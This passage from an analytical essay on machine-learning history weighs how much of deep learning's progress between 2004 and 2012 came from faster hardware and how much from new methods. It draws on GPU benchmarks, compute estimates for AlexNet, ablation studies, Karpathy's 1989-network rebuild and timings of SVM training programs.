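3. A small program called a pixel shader ran once for each pixel and calculated its "colour" from the textures. The four components of the colour were the four numbers.
4. Since pixels can't exchange results while the card is drawing, adding up a long sum took several further drawings.

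A network with two layers of weights needed about twenty different shaders. The connection between the graphics card and the rest of the computer was slow, so the weights stayed on the card during training.

The gains were modest. With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times faster than a basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's mathematical library made the Pentium 2.2 times faster, so the card was only about 1.5 times faster than the Pentium using the library. With 200 hidden units, the Pentium using the library was faster than the card. An ATI card ran up to seven times faster than the basic program, but it calculated with only 24 bits of precision. Training adds up many tiny changes to the weights, and at that precision the finished network made about twice as many errors.

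Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) found something similar for convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. They rewrote convolution as the multiplication of two matrices. Each row of the first matrix holds the image patch under one filter position, and each column of the second holds one filter, so the product contains every filter's output at every position. This made training on an ordinary CPU 2.4 to 3.0 times faster. Using a GPU made training 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original, which is only about a third faster than the improved CPU version if the two ranges refer to the same networks.

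### CUDA and the large speed-ups

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its graphics cards in a version of the common language C. Until then, programmers had to master the languages of computer graphics first, as Jang, Park and Jung (2008) complained in *Neural network implementation using cuda and openmp*. Much larger speed-ups followed within two years.

Alex Krizhevsky, an early user of GPUs, reported in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (April 2009) that his convolutions ran 125 to 150 times faster on a GPU than on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo. Convolution took up 90% of the training time. His network had one convolutional layer and, after about 20 minutes of training, classified 58% of small colour photographs correctly, compared with the 65% he had achieved with other methods. He had fast hardware three years before AlexNet, but had not yet designed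 a convolutional network that used it well.

Raina and colleagues timed pretraining on an Nvidia GTX 280 and on a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU. The times below are for one million training examples.

| Weights in the network | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 seconds | 184 seconds | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 93,586 seconds | 1,376 seconds | 68.0 |
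| 45 million | 125,381 seconds | 1,726 seconds | 72.6 |

In the last row, the GPU cuts the running time from a day and a half to 29 minutes. Raina and colleagues attribute the rise in the speed-up to the GPU's greater efficiency on large matrices, but their figures suggest that it came mainly from the CPU slowing down. Between the second and third rows, the number of weights grows about ninefold. The GPU took 7.5 times as long, roughly in proportion, while the CPU took 31 times as long. If the CPU's time had also grown in proportion to the weights, the speed-ups in the last two rows would have been about 19.

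The advantage was smaller for other models. A network in which each unit took input from only one patch of the image ran about ten times faster on the GPU, because its many small matrices gave the GPU less work to do in parallel.

### Intel's reply

Lee and colleagues, all of whom worked at Intel, suspected that many of the published speed-ups came from comparing carefully written GPU programs with careless CPU ones. They ran well-tuned versions of 14 common calculations on a Core i7-960 CPU and a GTX 280, the graphics card that Raina and colleagues had used. The GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average, and the CPU was faster on two of the 14 calculations.

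One earlier paper had claimed that a GPU simulated fluid flow 114 times faster than a CPU. Lee and colleagues reduced the gap to a factor of five by running the CPU version on all four cores, using vector instructions and rearranging the data in memory.

Intel had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and by the time the paper appeared in June 2010, Nvidia had already replaced the GTX 280 with faster cards. But the comparison also favoured the GPU by leaving out the time it takes to move data to and from the card. Researchers outside Intel had doubts too. *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, by Richard Vuduc and four colleagues at Georgia Tech, compared the two kinds of processor on three typical calculations. Feldman (2010) discussed it alongside the Intel study in *GPU Computing II*.

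The average speedup of 2.5 times is too low for neural networks, because it includes tasks such as sorting, for which GPUs are badly suited. On matrix multiplication, the GTX 280 reached 364 billion FLOP/s, 3.9 times as many as the Core i7. On convolution, it was 2.8 times as fast. Both speedups are far below the 72.6 times that Raina and colleagues measured on the same card and the 40 times that Cireşan and colleagues reported.

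The ratio of 3.9 shows how much more arithmetic the GPU could do than a CPU of about the same date. The larger ratios show what researchers gained by replacing their existing CPU program with a good GPU program, and they could have had part of that gain without buying a GPU.

### The gains side by side

The best way to compare the processors of 2012 with those of 2004 is to use well-tuned programs throughout. The table does this for matrix multiplication. It starts from Preshing's finding that a mainstream core of July 2010 was three times as fast as one of February 2004, and assumes the same ratio for matrix multiplication.

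| Hardware | Speed relative to one core of 2004 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One CPU core, 2012 | 4.6 | Preshing's trend line |
| Four-core CPU, 2010 | 12 | Four cores, each three times as fast |
| Four-core CPU, 2012 | 18 | Four cores, each 4.6 times as fast |
| One GTX 280 | About 46 | 3.9 times the four-core CPU of 2010 |
| One GTX 580, as used for AlexNet | About 80 | 1.7 times the peak of the GTX 280 |
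| Two GTX 580s | About 160 | No loss from sharing the work |
| Google's cluster of 16,000 cores | Up to 48,000 | Each core three times as fast, no loss from sharing the work |

The figures below the first row are estimates, and the last two are upper limits because processors that share a task spend time exchanging results. Intel's wider vector instructions could raise the 2012 CPU's figure by up to a factor of two.

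Hinton estimated that the computers of the 1980s were "millions of times too slow", which implies a speedup of roughly 70 times between 2004 and 2012 if progress was steady. One GTX 580 comes close to that factor, but a single CPU core falls far short of it. So the claim that faster processors explain the progress of these years can only be about parallel processors, and for the ImageNet result, only about GPUs.

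Jeffrey Dean, who worked on Google's cluster, tried to speed up neural networks as a student in 1990 by using 64 processors. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) writes that neural networks needed about a million times more computing power than the machines of 1990 had, and that such computers became available from about 2008 "thanks to Moore's law". At the growth rates Preshing reports, a single core would have become only about 1,000 to 2,000 times faster between 1990 and 2008. The remaining factor of 500 or more must have come from parallel hardware, or from buying more of it.

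### Faster chips and larger budgets

Buying more hardware is a different cause from better hardware. A training run's total compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = peak FLOP/s per chip × number of chips × training time × fraction of the peak achieved

Only the first of the four quantities is a property of the chip. Coates and colleagues call moving to GPUs "scaling up" and adding machines "scaling out". The fraction of the peak is seldom known, but the other three quantities set an upper limit on the training compute. The CPU rows in the next table assume 25.6 billion FLOP/s per core, the peak for one core of the Core i7 with vector instructions, which is high for 2006.

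| Training run | Processors | Time | Ceiling on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues' pretrained digit network, 2006 | One CPU core | 7 days | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Cireşan and colleagues' best digit network, 2010 | One GTX 280 | 4.8 days | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Two GTX 580s | 5 to 6 days | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Le and colleagues' network at Google, 2012 | 16,000 CPU cores | 3 days | 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

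The maximum computation available for a training run rose about 100-fold in the six years between the 2006 digit network and AlexNet. A faster chip contributed a factor of about 62 and a second card a factor of two, while AlexNet's shorter training time reduced the total a little. Very little of this increase required more money. Steinkraus and colleagues put the price of a high-end graphics card at $200 to $500 in 2005, and AlexNet's cards were also consumer products.

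Google's computing limit was another 70 times higher, almost entirely because of its budget, since its processors were ordinary CPUs. Forecasts should separate growth in budgets from growth in processor speed, because a company can spend a thousand times more on a project in a single year but can't repeat that increase many times. The project with the largest budget in 2012 also didn't produce that year's best classifier.

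Four runs are too few to establish a trend, and they probably used very different fractions of their processors' peak speed. Still, they suggest that the laboratories behind the digit records and AlexNet relied mainly on better chips that a university could afford.

### Are GPUs hardware or an idea?

Part of the factor of 80 arguably came from new ideas, because graphics cards needed new software before they could train networks.

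Software can be counted as a new idea if it changes what the network learns, and as hardware if it changes only how long the learning takes. The Nvidia card that Steinkraus and colleagues used produced networks exactly as accurate as those trained on the CPU, so a GPU program counts as hardware by this test. But so does rewriting convolution as matrix multiplication, which made an existing CPU up to three times faster. Good programming is a separate cause, and people who compare processors tend to credit the chip for it.

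The test isn't always conclusive, because researchers also changed their methods to suit the graphics cards. Raina and colleagues describe redesigning the learning algorithms as the main challenge. One method they adapted was sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. They replaced the usual algorithm with one that calculates the best amount of each building block separately and in parallel, then takes a step in the combined direction. It ran 5 to 15 times faster on a GPU than the older method on a CPU. In 2009, Krizhevsky's filters should have produced 33 × 33 outputs per image, but he kept only 32 × 32 because his card handled that number more efficiently. Both changes were small, and neither introduced a new principle of learning.

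The dates are a stronger reason to count GPUs as hardware. Oh and Jung submitted their paper in January 2004, and Microsoft first filed for a patent on the method in December 2003, naming Steinkraus, Buck and Simard as inventors. The idea of running neural networks on graphics cards was therefore available at the start of the period. It made little difference at first because the cards of 2005 were barely faster than a well-programmed Pentium. The cards then improved quickly, as Steinkraus and colleagues had predicted, and CUDA made them much easier to program.

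Researchers still had to write the programs. In 2009 Krizhevsky could find no existing code for the kind of convolution he needed, so he wrote his own. But he had heard from LeCun that students at the University of California, Irvine, claimed a 100-fold speed-up for convolutional networks, and Cireşan's group in Lugano had a fast program by 2011. Since several groups did this work within about two years, it probably didn't require a rare insight. A researcher in 2004 who received a GTX 580 and CUDA would already have known what to program, though writing the code would have taken a lot of work.

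The new hardware did not help every method equally. Steinkraus and colleagues decided against using their graphics card for SVMs, decision trees and boosting because these methods spend too much time fetching data from memory. Neural networks suited the card because they do a great deal of arithmetic on weights that can stay in place. Other researchers had SVMs running on GPUs by 2008, but at first the GPU, the processor that improved most after 2004, suited neural networks, which most researchers had given up on, better than the methods that led the field in 2004.

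## Old methods on new hardware, and new methods on old hardware

Methods and machines from 2004 and 2012 can be combined in four ways, but historical results exist only for the two combinations in which both date from the same year. The dispute over whether hardware or ideas drove progress is about the other two, 2004 methods on 2012 machines and 2012 methods on 2004 machines.

If all four use the competition's 1.2 million photographs, these are the top-5 errors to expect.

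| | Machines of 2004 | Machines of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2004 | The starting point, which nobody measured on ImageNet | About 16% if faster hardware was enough, clearly higher if new ideas were needed |
| Methods of 2012 | About 16% if new ideas were enough, clearly higher if faster hardware was needed | 16.4% (AlexNet) |

The two combinations need different kinds of evidence. A computer from 2004 can carry out the same calculation as one from 2012 and get the same answer, but it takes longer. Whether new methods would have worked on old machines therefore depends on how long they would have taken to run, which can be estimated with arithmetic. An old method on a new machine produces a different network, and somebody has to train that network to find out how good it is.

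### How much arithmetic AlexNet took

Nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of multiply-adds, in which a unit multiplies one input by its weight and adds the product to its sum. We can count them for one image from the number of units in each layer and the number of weights per unit, which follow from the layer sizes in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. For example, each unit in the second layer takes its inputs from a 5 × 5 patch of the outputs of 48 filters, so it has 1,200 weights.

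| Layer | Units | Weights per unit | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 290,400 | 363 | 105.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 186,624 | 1,200 | 223.9 |
| Convolutional 3 | 64,896 | 2,304 | 149.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 64,896 | 1,728 | 112.1 |
| Convolutional 5 | 43,264 | 1,728 | 74.8 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37.7 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 |
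| Total | | | About 724 |

Three multiplications turn this total into the training compute:

1. A multiply-add is two FLOP, so one forward pass takes about 1.45 billion FLOP.
2. The backward sweep costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the computer works out one set of slopes for the weights and another for the outputs of the layer below. Forward and backward together take three times the forward pass, or about 4.3 billion FLOP.
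3. Training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, which makes 108 million images and about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives the same figure from its own count. It also estimates the total from the training time, assuming that the two GTX 580s ran at a third of their peak speed, and gets 5.0 × 10¹⁷, which is close to the count. The count implies that the cards ran at 29% to 34% of their peak over the five to six days of training.

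### One run on a Pentium 4

*A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2005) gives the theoretical peak of a 3.7 GHz Pentium 4 with vector instructions as 14.8 billion FLOP/s. That is four operations per clock cycle, so a 3.2 GHz model could do 12.8 billion per second. At a third of this peak, the 3.2 GHz model would take about one second to process a photograph, and training AlexNet required doing this 108 million times.

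| Hardware | Speed at a third of peak (billion FLOP/s) | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| One Pentium 4, 2004 | 4.3 | 3.5 years |
| One core 4.6 times as fast, 2012 | 20 | 9 months |
| Four such cores | 79 | 10 weeks |
| Two GTX 580s | 1,054 | 5.2 days |

The last row is close to the five to six days that Krizhevsky and colleagues reported. The second row uses the rise in single-core speed that Preshing measured. With that rise alone, training would still have taken nine months, which is too long for a network that may not work.

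The assumption of one third of peak speed is less certain for the Pentium than for the graphics cards. OpenAI usually assumes 17% for CPUs, and at that rate the run would have taken nearly seven years. But a well-tuned matrix multiplication reached 92% of peak on Intel's later Core i7, and at that rate the Pentium would have finished in 15 months. The earlier estimate that two GTX 580s were up to 160 times as fast as a 2004 CPU core gives about 2.4 years. The run would have been slow at any of these speeds, but not impossible.

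Memory would have been less of a problem than speed. AlexNet's 60 million parameters take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and their gradients and momentum terms take up another 240 megabytes each. The outputs of all the units for a batch of 128 images add about 330 megabytes, but a CPU that processes the images one at a time and sums the gradients needs less than 3 megabytes for the outputs. A 32-bit processor can address four gigabytes, so AlexNet would have fitted in a well-equipped PC.

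The chip also has to fetch numbers from memory quickly enough. Tom's Hardware's *Academic non-graphics applications see ATI's X1800XT in the lead* lists a 3.0 GHz Pentium 4 at 12 billion FLOP/s with 5.96 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or half a byte per operation. The GTX 580 could fetch 192.4 gigabytes per second (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024, *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*), or about an eighth of a byte per operation, so the Pentium had four times as much bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. Reading every weight once would have taken the Pentium 0.04 seconds, so several readings per photograph would have added little to the one second of arithmetic.

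### Reproducing AlexNet and discovering it

Krizhevsky did not know in advance which network to train, so the time for one run understates the computing he needed. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it, on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, until it beat its competitors. Two GTX 580s could complete about 66 full-length runs in a year. One Pentium 4 would have needed about 230 years to do the same amount of arithmetic.

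Krizhevsky presumably cut many of his trials short, and a researcher in 2004 could have done the same. But even a tenth of that computing would have taken the Pentium 23 years, and the five finished networks that used only the supplied data would have taken it over 17. So a researcher with one PC and complete instructions could have reproduced a single AlexNet by about 2007, but discovering it by trial and error would have taken far too long.

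A laboratory could have bought more PCs. About 230 Pentium 4s would match the two graphics cards if exchanging data between machines took no time, but it would have been slow. If 128 machines each processed one photograph per training step, the arithmetic would take a second. Each machine would then have to send 240 megabytes of gradients and receive 240 megabytes of updated weights. Gigabit Ethernet carries at most 125 megabytes per second, so this would take about four more seconds, even if the machines also shared the job of adding up the gradients. At five seconds per step, AlexNet's 840,000 steps would take seven weeks.

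Better software could have cut this traffic, since the convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic with about 4% of the weights. But few people knew how to write such software, even later. OpenAI describes the infrastructure for training on many GPUs as uncommon from 2012 to 2014.

Graphics cards of the period were less useful for machine learning than their speed suggested. Owens and colleagues report that an ATI X800 XT, which cost $447 in June 2005, could sustain over 63 billion FLOP/s, enough to train AlexNet in 86 days. However, Steinkraus and colleagues had found ATI's arithmetic too imprecise for good results, and an Nvidia card only about 1.5 times faster than a well-programmed Pentium. Training AlexNet at the Nvidia card's speed would have taken over two years. Owens and colleagues thought graphics hardware was intrinsically difficult to program, but CUDA, which made Nvidia's cards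 easier to program, arrived only two years later.

These alternatives show that the computing available in 2004 or 2012 depended on the budget as well as the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu simulated the largest training run that GTX 580s could have completed in three months while staying above 80% of the cards' achievable speed. The result was 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 million times AlexNet's compute. The run would have required 16 million cards, at a cost of around $5 billion, and ways of dividing the work that are common now but that Krizhevsky did not have.

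A fair comparison therefore has to hold the budget roughly constant. In OpenAI's analysis, the compute behind well-known results doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012. Extending that trend back from AlexNet gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for an ambitious project in 2004, or 80 days on one Pentium 4. The pre-2012 estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but they suggest that AlexNet would have needed about sixteen times as much compute as an ambitious project of 2004. Someone who was sure that it would work might have accepted the expense, but nobody was sure, and getting the evidence would have required experiments that were too slow to run on the machines of the time.

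### Old components in AlexNet

If faster hardware drove progress, old methods should work better on new machines. Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig on a network that he and his fellow graduate students built in the early 1980s, after a talk by Hinton. They ran it on its first real problem overnight and then for another day, but it did not converge, so they gave up. Norvig says that with today's computing power, "it probably would have converged after five seconds".

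Norvig was guessing, but other researchers have tried old components in an AlexNet-like network on ImageNet. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) trained dozens of networks on the competition's photographs, usually changing one thing at a time. They started from CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. They cut each run to about a day on a single newer graphics card by shrinking the images to 128 × 128 pixels and halving the width of two fully connected layers.

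| Change to the network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReLUs, 1.2 million images) | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| Tanh units | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| No function f at all | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| Logistic units | Did not train | Did not train |
| Logistic units with batch normalisation | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 800,000 training images | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| 400,000 training images | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| 200,000 training images | 30.5% | 69.5% |
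| Half the width | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Twice the width | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Four times the width | 56.3% | 43.7% |

Replacing ReLUs with tanh units raised the error by seven points. Krizhevsky's team had measured only the ReLU's effect on training speed. On the 2010 photographs, AlexNet's top-1 error was 8.2 points lower than the best hand-designed system's. If tanh units had also raised the full-size network's error by seven points, AlexNet would have lost nearly all of that lead.

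The disadvantage of using tanh may be smaller than the seven points measured. Every network trained for the same number of steps, and tanh networks learn more slowly, so the tanh network might have caught up with more training. It also used a learning-rate schedule developed on ReLU networks.

A bigger computer might also have made up for the lower accuracy of tanh units. Doubling the width of the ReLU network raised its accuracy by 6.2 points and required about four times the arithmetic in most layers. If a tanh network gained as much, it would reach 46.3%, almost the same as the ReLU network at its original width. The fourfold increase in arithmetic is close to the sixfold difference in training speed, and supports the estimate that the ReLU brought the result forward by a few years.

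But widening soon brought little benefit. Going from four to 5.7 times the original width, which roughly doubles the arithmetic again, added only 0.2 points. VGGNet, a deeper network that followed AlexNet, reached 65.1% on the same small images. By OpenAI's figures, VGGNet takes about 21 times as much arithmetic as AlexNet for a full-size image, and quadrupling CaffeNet's width multiplies its arithmetic by about 16. The deeper design was therefore almost nine points better than the widened CaffeNet with a broadly similar amount of arithmetic. This suggests that a laboratory with more hardware still had to know how to use it well, though someone who credits hardware for the progress could reply that adding layers is just another way of making a network bigger.

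The logistic network is the clearest counterexample to Norvig's guess. Mishkin and colleagues trained it on a modern graphics card with over a million photographs, yet its error never began to fall, and it is not clear that more time would have helped. They later got it to train by adding batch normalisation, a 2015 method that rescales the numbers passing between layers, and it then did slightly better than the plain ReLU network. So the old function needed a new idea to work, but that idea did not have to be the ReLU.

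Training set size mattered at least as much as the choice of unit. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points with 200,000 images, a sixth of the full set. Even that is far more than the standard collections of 2004 contained. Giving 32% of the training images a random wrong label also reduced accuracy, to 40.1%, about the same as with 400,000 correctly labelled images.

### How far pre-2004 components get

The tanh network is the closest to a 2004 network on ImageNet, but it used two later methods. It kept dropout in two layers, and its starting weights came from a procedure that Mishkin and Matas published in 2016, which adjusts each layer until its outputs have a variance of 1. Both probably helped, so a network of the same size with only pre-2004 components would probably score below 40.1% under the same training schedule.

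It is hard to say how far below, because nobody tested the ordinary network without dropout. The one comparison with and without dropout used a network with stochastic pooling, which picks one output from each block at random instead of taking the maximum. Dropout raised that network's accuracy from 42.9% to 43.8%, much less than the difference between the two networks in the dropout paper. But stochastic pooling also adds noise during training, so it may already have provided some of the same benefit.

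Some of AlexNet's other new features look dispensable. CaffeNet, as Mishkin and colleagues set it up, has no response normalisation. Overlapping pooling, which had helped AlexNet by 0.4 points, scored 47.1%, against 48.4% for the older non-overlapping kind. They attribute this to non-overlapping pooling leaving a larger grid of outputs for the next layer (4 × 4 instead of 3 × 3). Overlapping pooling won when they added a border of zeros to make its grid larger still.

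The most important combinations remain untested. One is a network with tanh, small random starting weights and no dropout. Another is the same network made twice as wide or trained six times as long, as a 2004 researcher with 2012 hardware could have done. Mishkin and colleagues found that combining several improvements gave a total gain only slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The losses from removing improvements may not add up as neatly when one of them is dropout, which matters more in a larger network.

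The shrunken AlexNet used smaller images, which cut training time by roughly a factor of ten, so a Pentium 4 might have trained it in about four months. Its top-1 error of 52.9% is worse than the 47.1% of the hand-designed system that won in 2010, although the two figures come from different test images. But that system did not exist in 2004 either, so a small AlexNet might have led the field in 2004 if somebody had supplied the design and the photographs.

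### A network from 1989 on a modern laptop

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on the CPU of a MacBook Air in 2022, roughly 3,000 times faster.

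The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His network got 4.09% of the test images wrong, against 5.00% in 1989. Since the images were different, this is a rough match and not an improvement. He then added newer methods one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. The third column below shows when the methods became available.

| Network | Training images | Period of the added method | Test error |
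|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of 1989 | 7,291 | – | 4.09% |
| Plus an error function better suited to classification | 7,291 | Before 2004 | 4.38% |
| Plus AdamW, a newer optimiser | 7,291 | After 2012 | 3.59% |
| Plus shifting images by up to one pixel | 7,291 | Before 2004 | 2.19% |
| Plus dropout and ReLUs | 7,291 | 2004 to 2012 | 1.59% |
| Reproduction of 1989, more data | 50,000 | – | 2.74% |
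| All the newer methods, more data | 50,000 | – | 1.25% |

With the data held fixed, newer methods cut the error by about 60%. They also made training take almost four times as long, so the improved network would have taken nearly 12 days to train on the 1989 workstation. For this small task, new methods would have worked on old hardware. Training on about seven times as much data cut the original network's error by a third and the improved network's error from 1.59% to 1.25%.

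Faster hardware alone did little to reduce the error. Karpathy found that training the original network for longer gave no substantial improvement, and an Nvidia A100, a powerful modern GPU, was slower than the laptop because the network was too small to use its full capacity. He would have needed a larger network to benefit from the hardware. He thought that a time traveller to 1989 would soon run out of improvements without a bigger computer.

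Most of the 60% gain came from methods outside 2004–2012, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the dispute about AlexNet. Only dropout and ReLUs belong to that period, and together they removed about 12 of the 50 mistakes that the newer methods removed. Karpathy made all these comparisons on the same 2,007 test images, so a difference of 12 could partly be luck. He also found that replacing tanh with ReLUs made little difference in the original network, whereas it mattered a good deal in the much deeper CaffeNet.

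AlexNet and the 1989 network also differ too much in scale for a direct comparison, since training AlexNet took about seven million times as many operations. A researcher in 2004 could have trained the 1989 network as often as they liked, so computing power no longer limited work on tasks of that size. It became a limit again when researchers began training on a million photographs.

### What hindsight adds

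Anyone who runs a cross-period test already knows which designs worked. The calculation for the Pentium 4 starts from AlexNet's finished design, including its eight layers, filter sizes and schedule for lowering the learning rate. Mishkin and colleagues put tanh units into the same design. A researcher in 2004 who received a pair of GTX 580s would have had none of these settings, and might have spent years on networks that were too shallow or learning rates that were too high. This hindsight makes both mixed cells look better in a test than they would have in practice.

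Tests can also be biased against old methods. A design that suits ReLUs and dropout may not suit tanh units without dropout, so swapping an old component into the new design can make the component look worse than it was. To correct for this, someone would have to tune the old network as carefully as Krizhevsky tuned his.

Training settings can matter as much as the methods themselves. When Mishkin and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily instead of in sudden drops, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 49.3%. With the same steady decline and half as many training steps, the network still reached 46.6%. Changing how the learning rate falls takes a line or two of code and would have worked on any computer.

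Such improvements add up over longer periods. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Dividing the Pentium's 3.5 years by 44 gives 29 days. So a laboratory in 2004 with the methods of 2019 and ImageNet's photographs could have matched AlexNet on one PC in about a month, provided that the newer network used the chip as efficiently as AlexNet.

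This is a strong argument that ideas can replace hardware, but it relies on ideas from 2019, seven years after AlexNet. Those ideas came out of experiments on machines much faster than AlexNet's, so the argument doesn't show that the hardware of 2012 was unnecessary.

### The experiment that would fill the gaps

On 20 March 2025, the Computer History Museum in California released the original 2012 source code of AlexNet, the most useful thing experimenters had been missing. The release followed five years of work with Google, which had bought the team's company. Many of the programs called AlexNet that were already online were recreations based on the paper, as Hsu explains. Experimenters can now start from the code Krizhevsky ran.

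The experiment would train two families of networks on the 2012 competition's photographs. One uses the original code. The other replaces everything that arrived after 2004 with older methods: it uses tanh units and small random starting weights, omits dropout and response normalisation, and keeps convolution, momentum, random crops and mirror images. Each family gets the same total budget for its trial runs and final run. An automatic search picks the settings within ranges that the experimenter fixes in advance from papers of the right period. This removes much of the hindsight, though the choice of convolutional networks still relies on it.

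The experimenter can limit the number of operations instead of finding a working Pentium 4. A year on two GTX 580s at a third of their peak comes to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A year on one Pentium 4 comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is less than a third of a single AlexNet run and has to cover all the trials as well. The amount of compute needed is no longer a serious obstacle. The larger budget equals only about 70 AlexNet runs, while OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

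If the old family came close to a top-5 error of 16% with the larger budget, faster hardware and the photographs were enough, and dropout and ReLUs were useful but not necessary. If it stayed near the 26% of the hand-designed systems, new ideas were needed. An error of about 20% would be harder to interpret. The experimenter could then raise the old family's budget until it matched AlexNet, if it ever did, and calculate how many years of hardware progress the extra computing represents. Adding back dropout and ReLUs separately would show whether either one accounts for most of the difference, or whether a large network needs both.

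## Progress outside neural networks

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that would show whether AlexNet owed more to faster processors or to new ideas, but researchers working outside neural networks did compare old and new methods on the same data, sometimes on the same computer. Their work made up most of machine learning between 2004 and 2012, and included training SVMs to sort documents, translating text using word statistics and predicting which films a customer would like.

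### Hours of training cut to about a second

RCV1 is a collection of about 800,000 Reuters news stories. A standard task is to decide whether a story belongs to the category CCAT, which covers corporate and industrial news. A linear SVM gives each of about 47,000 words a weight, adds up the weighted scores of the words in a story, and uses the sign of the sum to classify the story. Bottou (2010), in *Large-Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared three programs that learn these weights from 781,265 stories.

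| Program | Released | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM-Light | 1998 | 23,642 seconds (6.6 hours) | 6.02% |
| SVM-Perf | 2006 | 66 seconds | 6.03% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 2007 | 1.4 seconds | 6.02% |

The newest program was nearly 17,000 times as fast as the oldest. At the rate single CPU cores improved after 2004, hardware improvements would take about 50 years to match that speedup.

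Bottou does not name the computer. According to his web page *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)*, the two slower times come from a machine 30% slower than the one he used later, and the 1.4 seconds may come from either machine. A difference of 30% hardly matters here. *Pegasos* (Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro, 2007) reports a better-controlled comparison, with SVM-Perf and its own stochastic program timed on the same 2.8 GHz processor, though it takes the times for SVM-Light from an earlier paper.

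| Task | Examples | Pegasos | SVM-Perf | SVM-Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories (RCV1) | 804,414 | 2 s | 77 s | 20,075 s |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 6 s | 85 s | 25,514 s |
| Physics abstracts | 62,369 | 2 s | 5 s | 80 s |

Pegasos was 40 times as fast as SVM-Light on the physics abstracts and 10,000 times as fast on the news stories. The new idea therefore increased speed far more on large datasets than on small ones.

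### Why a worse optimiser wins

All three programs look for the weights w that minimise

(λ/2)·‖w‖² + average of max(0, 1 − y·(w·x))

where x lists the word scores of one story and y is +1 or −1. The first term keeps the weights small, which widens the gap between the classes. The second penalises stories that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

The running time of SVM-Light and similar programs grows faster than the number of examples. Joachims (2006), in *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time*, avoided this with SVM-Perf. In each round, the program goes through all the examples, combines those that incur a penalty into a single constraint, and solves the problem again with that constraint added. Joachims proved that the limit on the number of rounds does not depend on the number of examples, so training on twice as many examples takes about twice as long.

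Stochastic gradient descent doesn't wait for a full pass. It picks one story at random and changes the weights immediately:

- if y·(w·x) > 1, then w ← w − γλw;
- otherwise, w ← w − γ(λw − yx).

The step size γ shrinks as training goes on. A typical story contains about 75 of the 47,000 words, so a step takes only a few hundred operations. Shrinking every weight at every step would take far more, so both stochastic programs store w as a list of numbers with a single multiplier and shrink only the multiplier. One pass through all the stories then takes roughly 100 million multiply-adds, which a processor of the time could do in about a second.

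The method is bad at finding the exact minimum, because each step follows one story and may point the wrong way. To explain why this does little harm, Bottou divides the excess error, the amount by which a classifier falls short of the best possible one, into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a linear rule can't express the best answer, and estimation error arises because the training examples are a limited sample. Optimisation error comes from stopping before the exact minimum. Once it is much smaller than the other two, further precision wastes time. Bottou tested this by comparing stochastic gradient descent with TRON, a program that finds the minimum very accurately. TRON eventually became the more precise of the two, but only long after performance on new stories had stopped improving.

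In his theory, stochastic gradient descent needs time proportional to 1/ε to bring the excess error down to ε. Ordinary gradient descent, which goes through the whole training set before each step, needs about (1/ε)^(1/α) · log²(1/ε), where α is between ½ and 1 depending on the problem. If α is ½, halving ε doubles the time for the stochastic method and more than quadruples it for the ordinary one.

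### How much the speed-up proves

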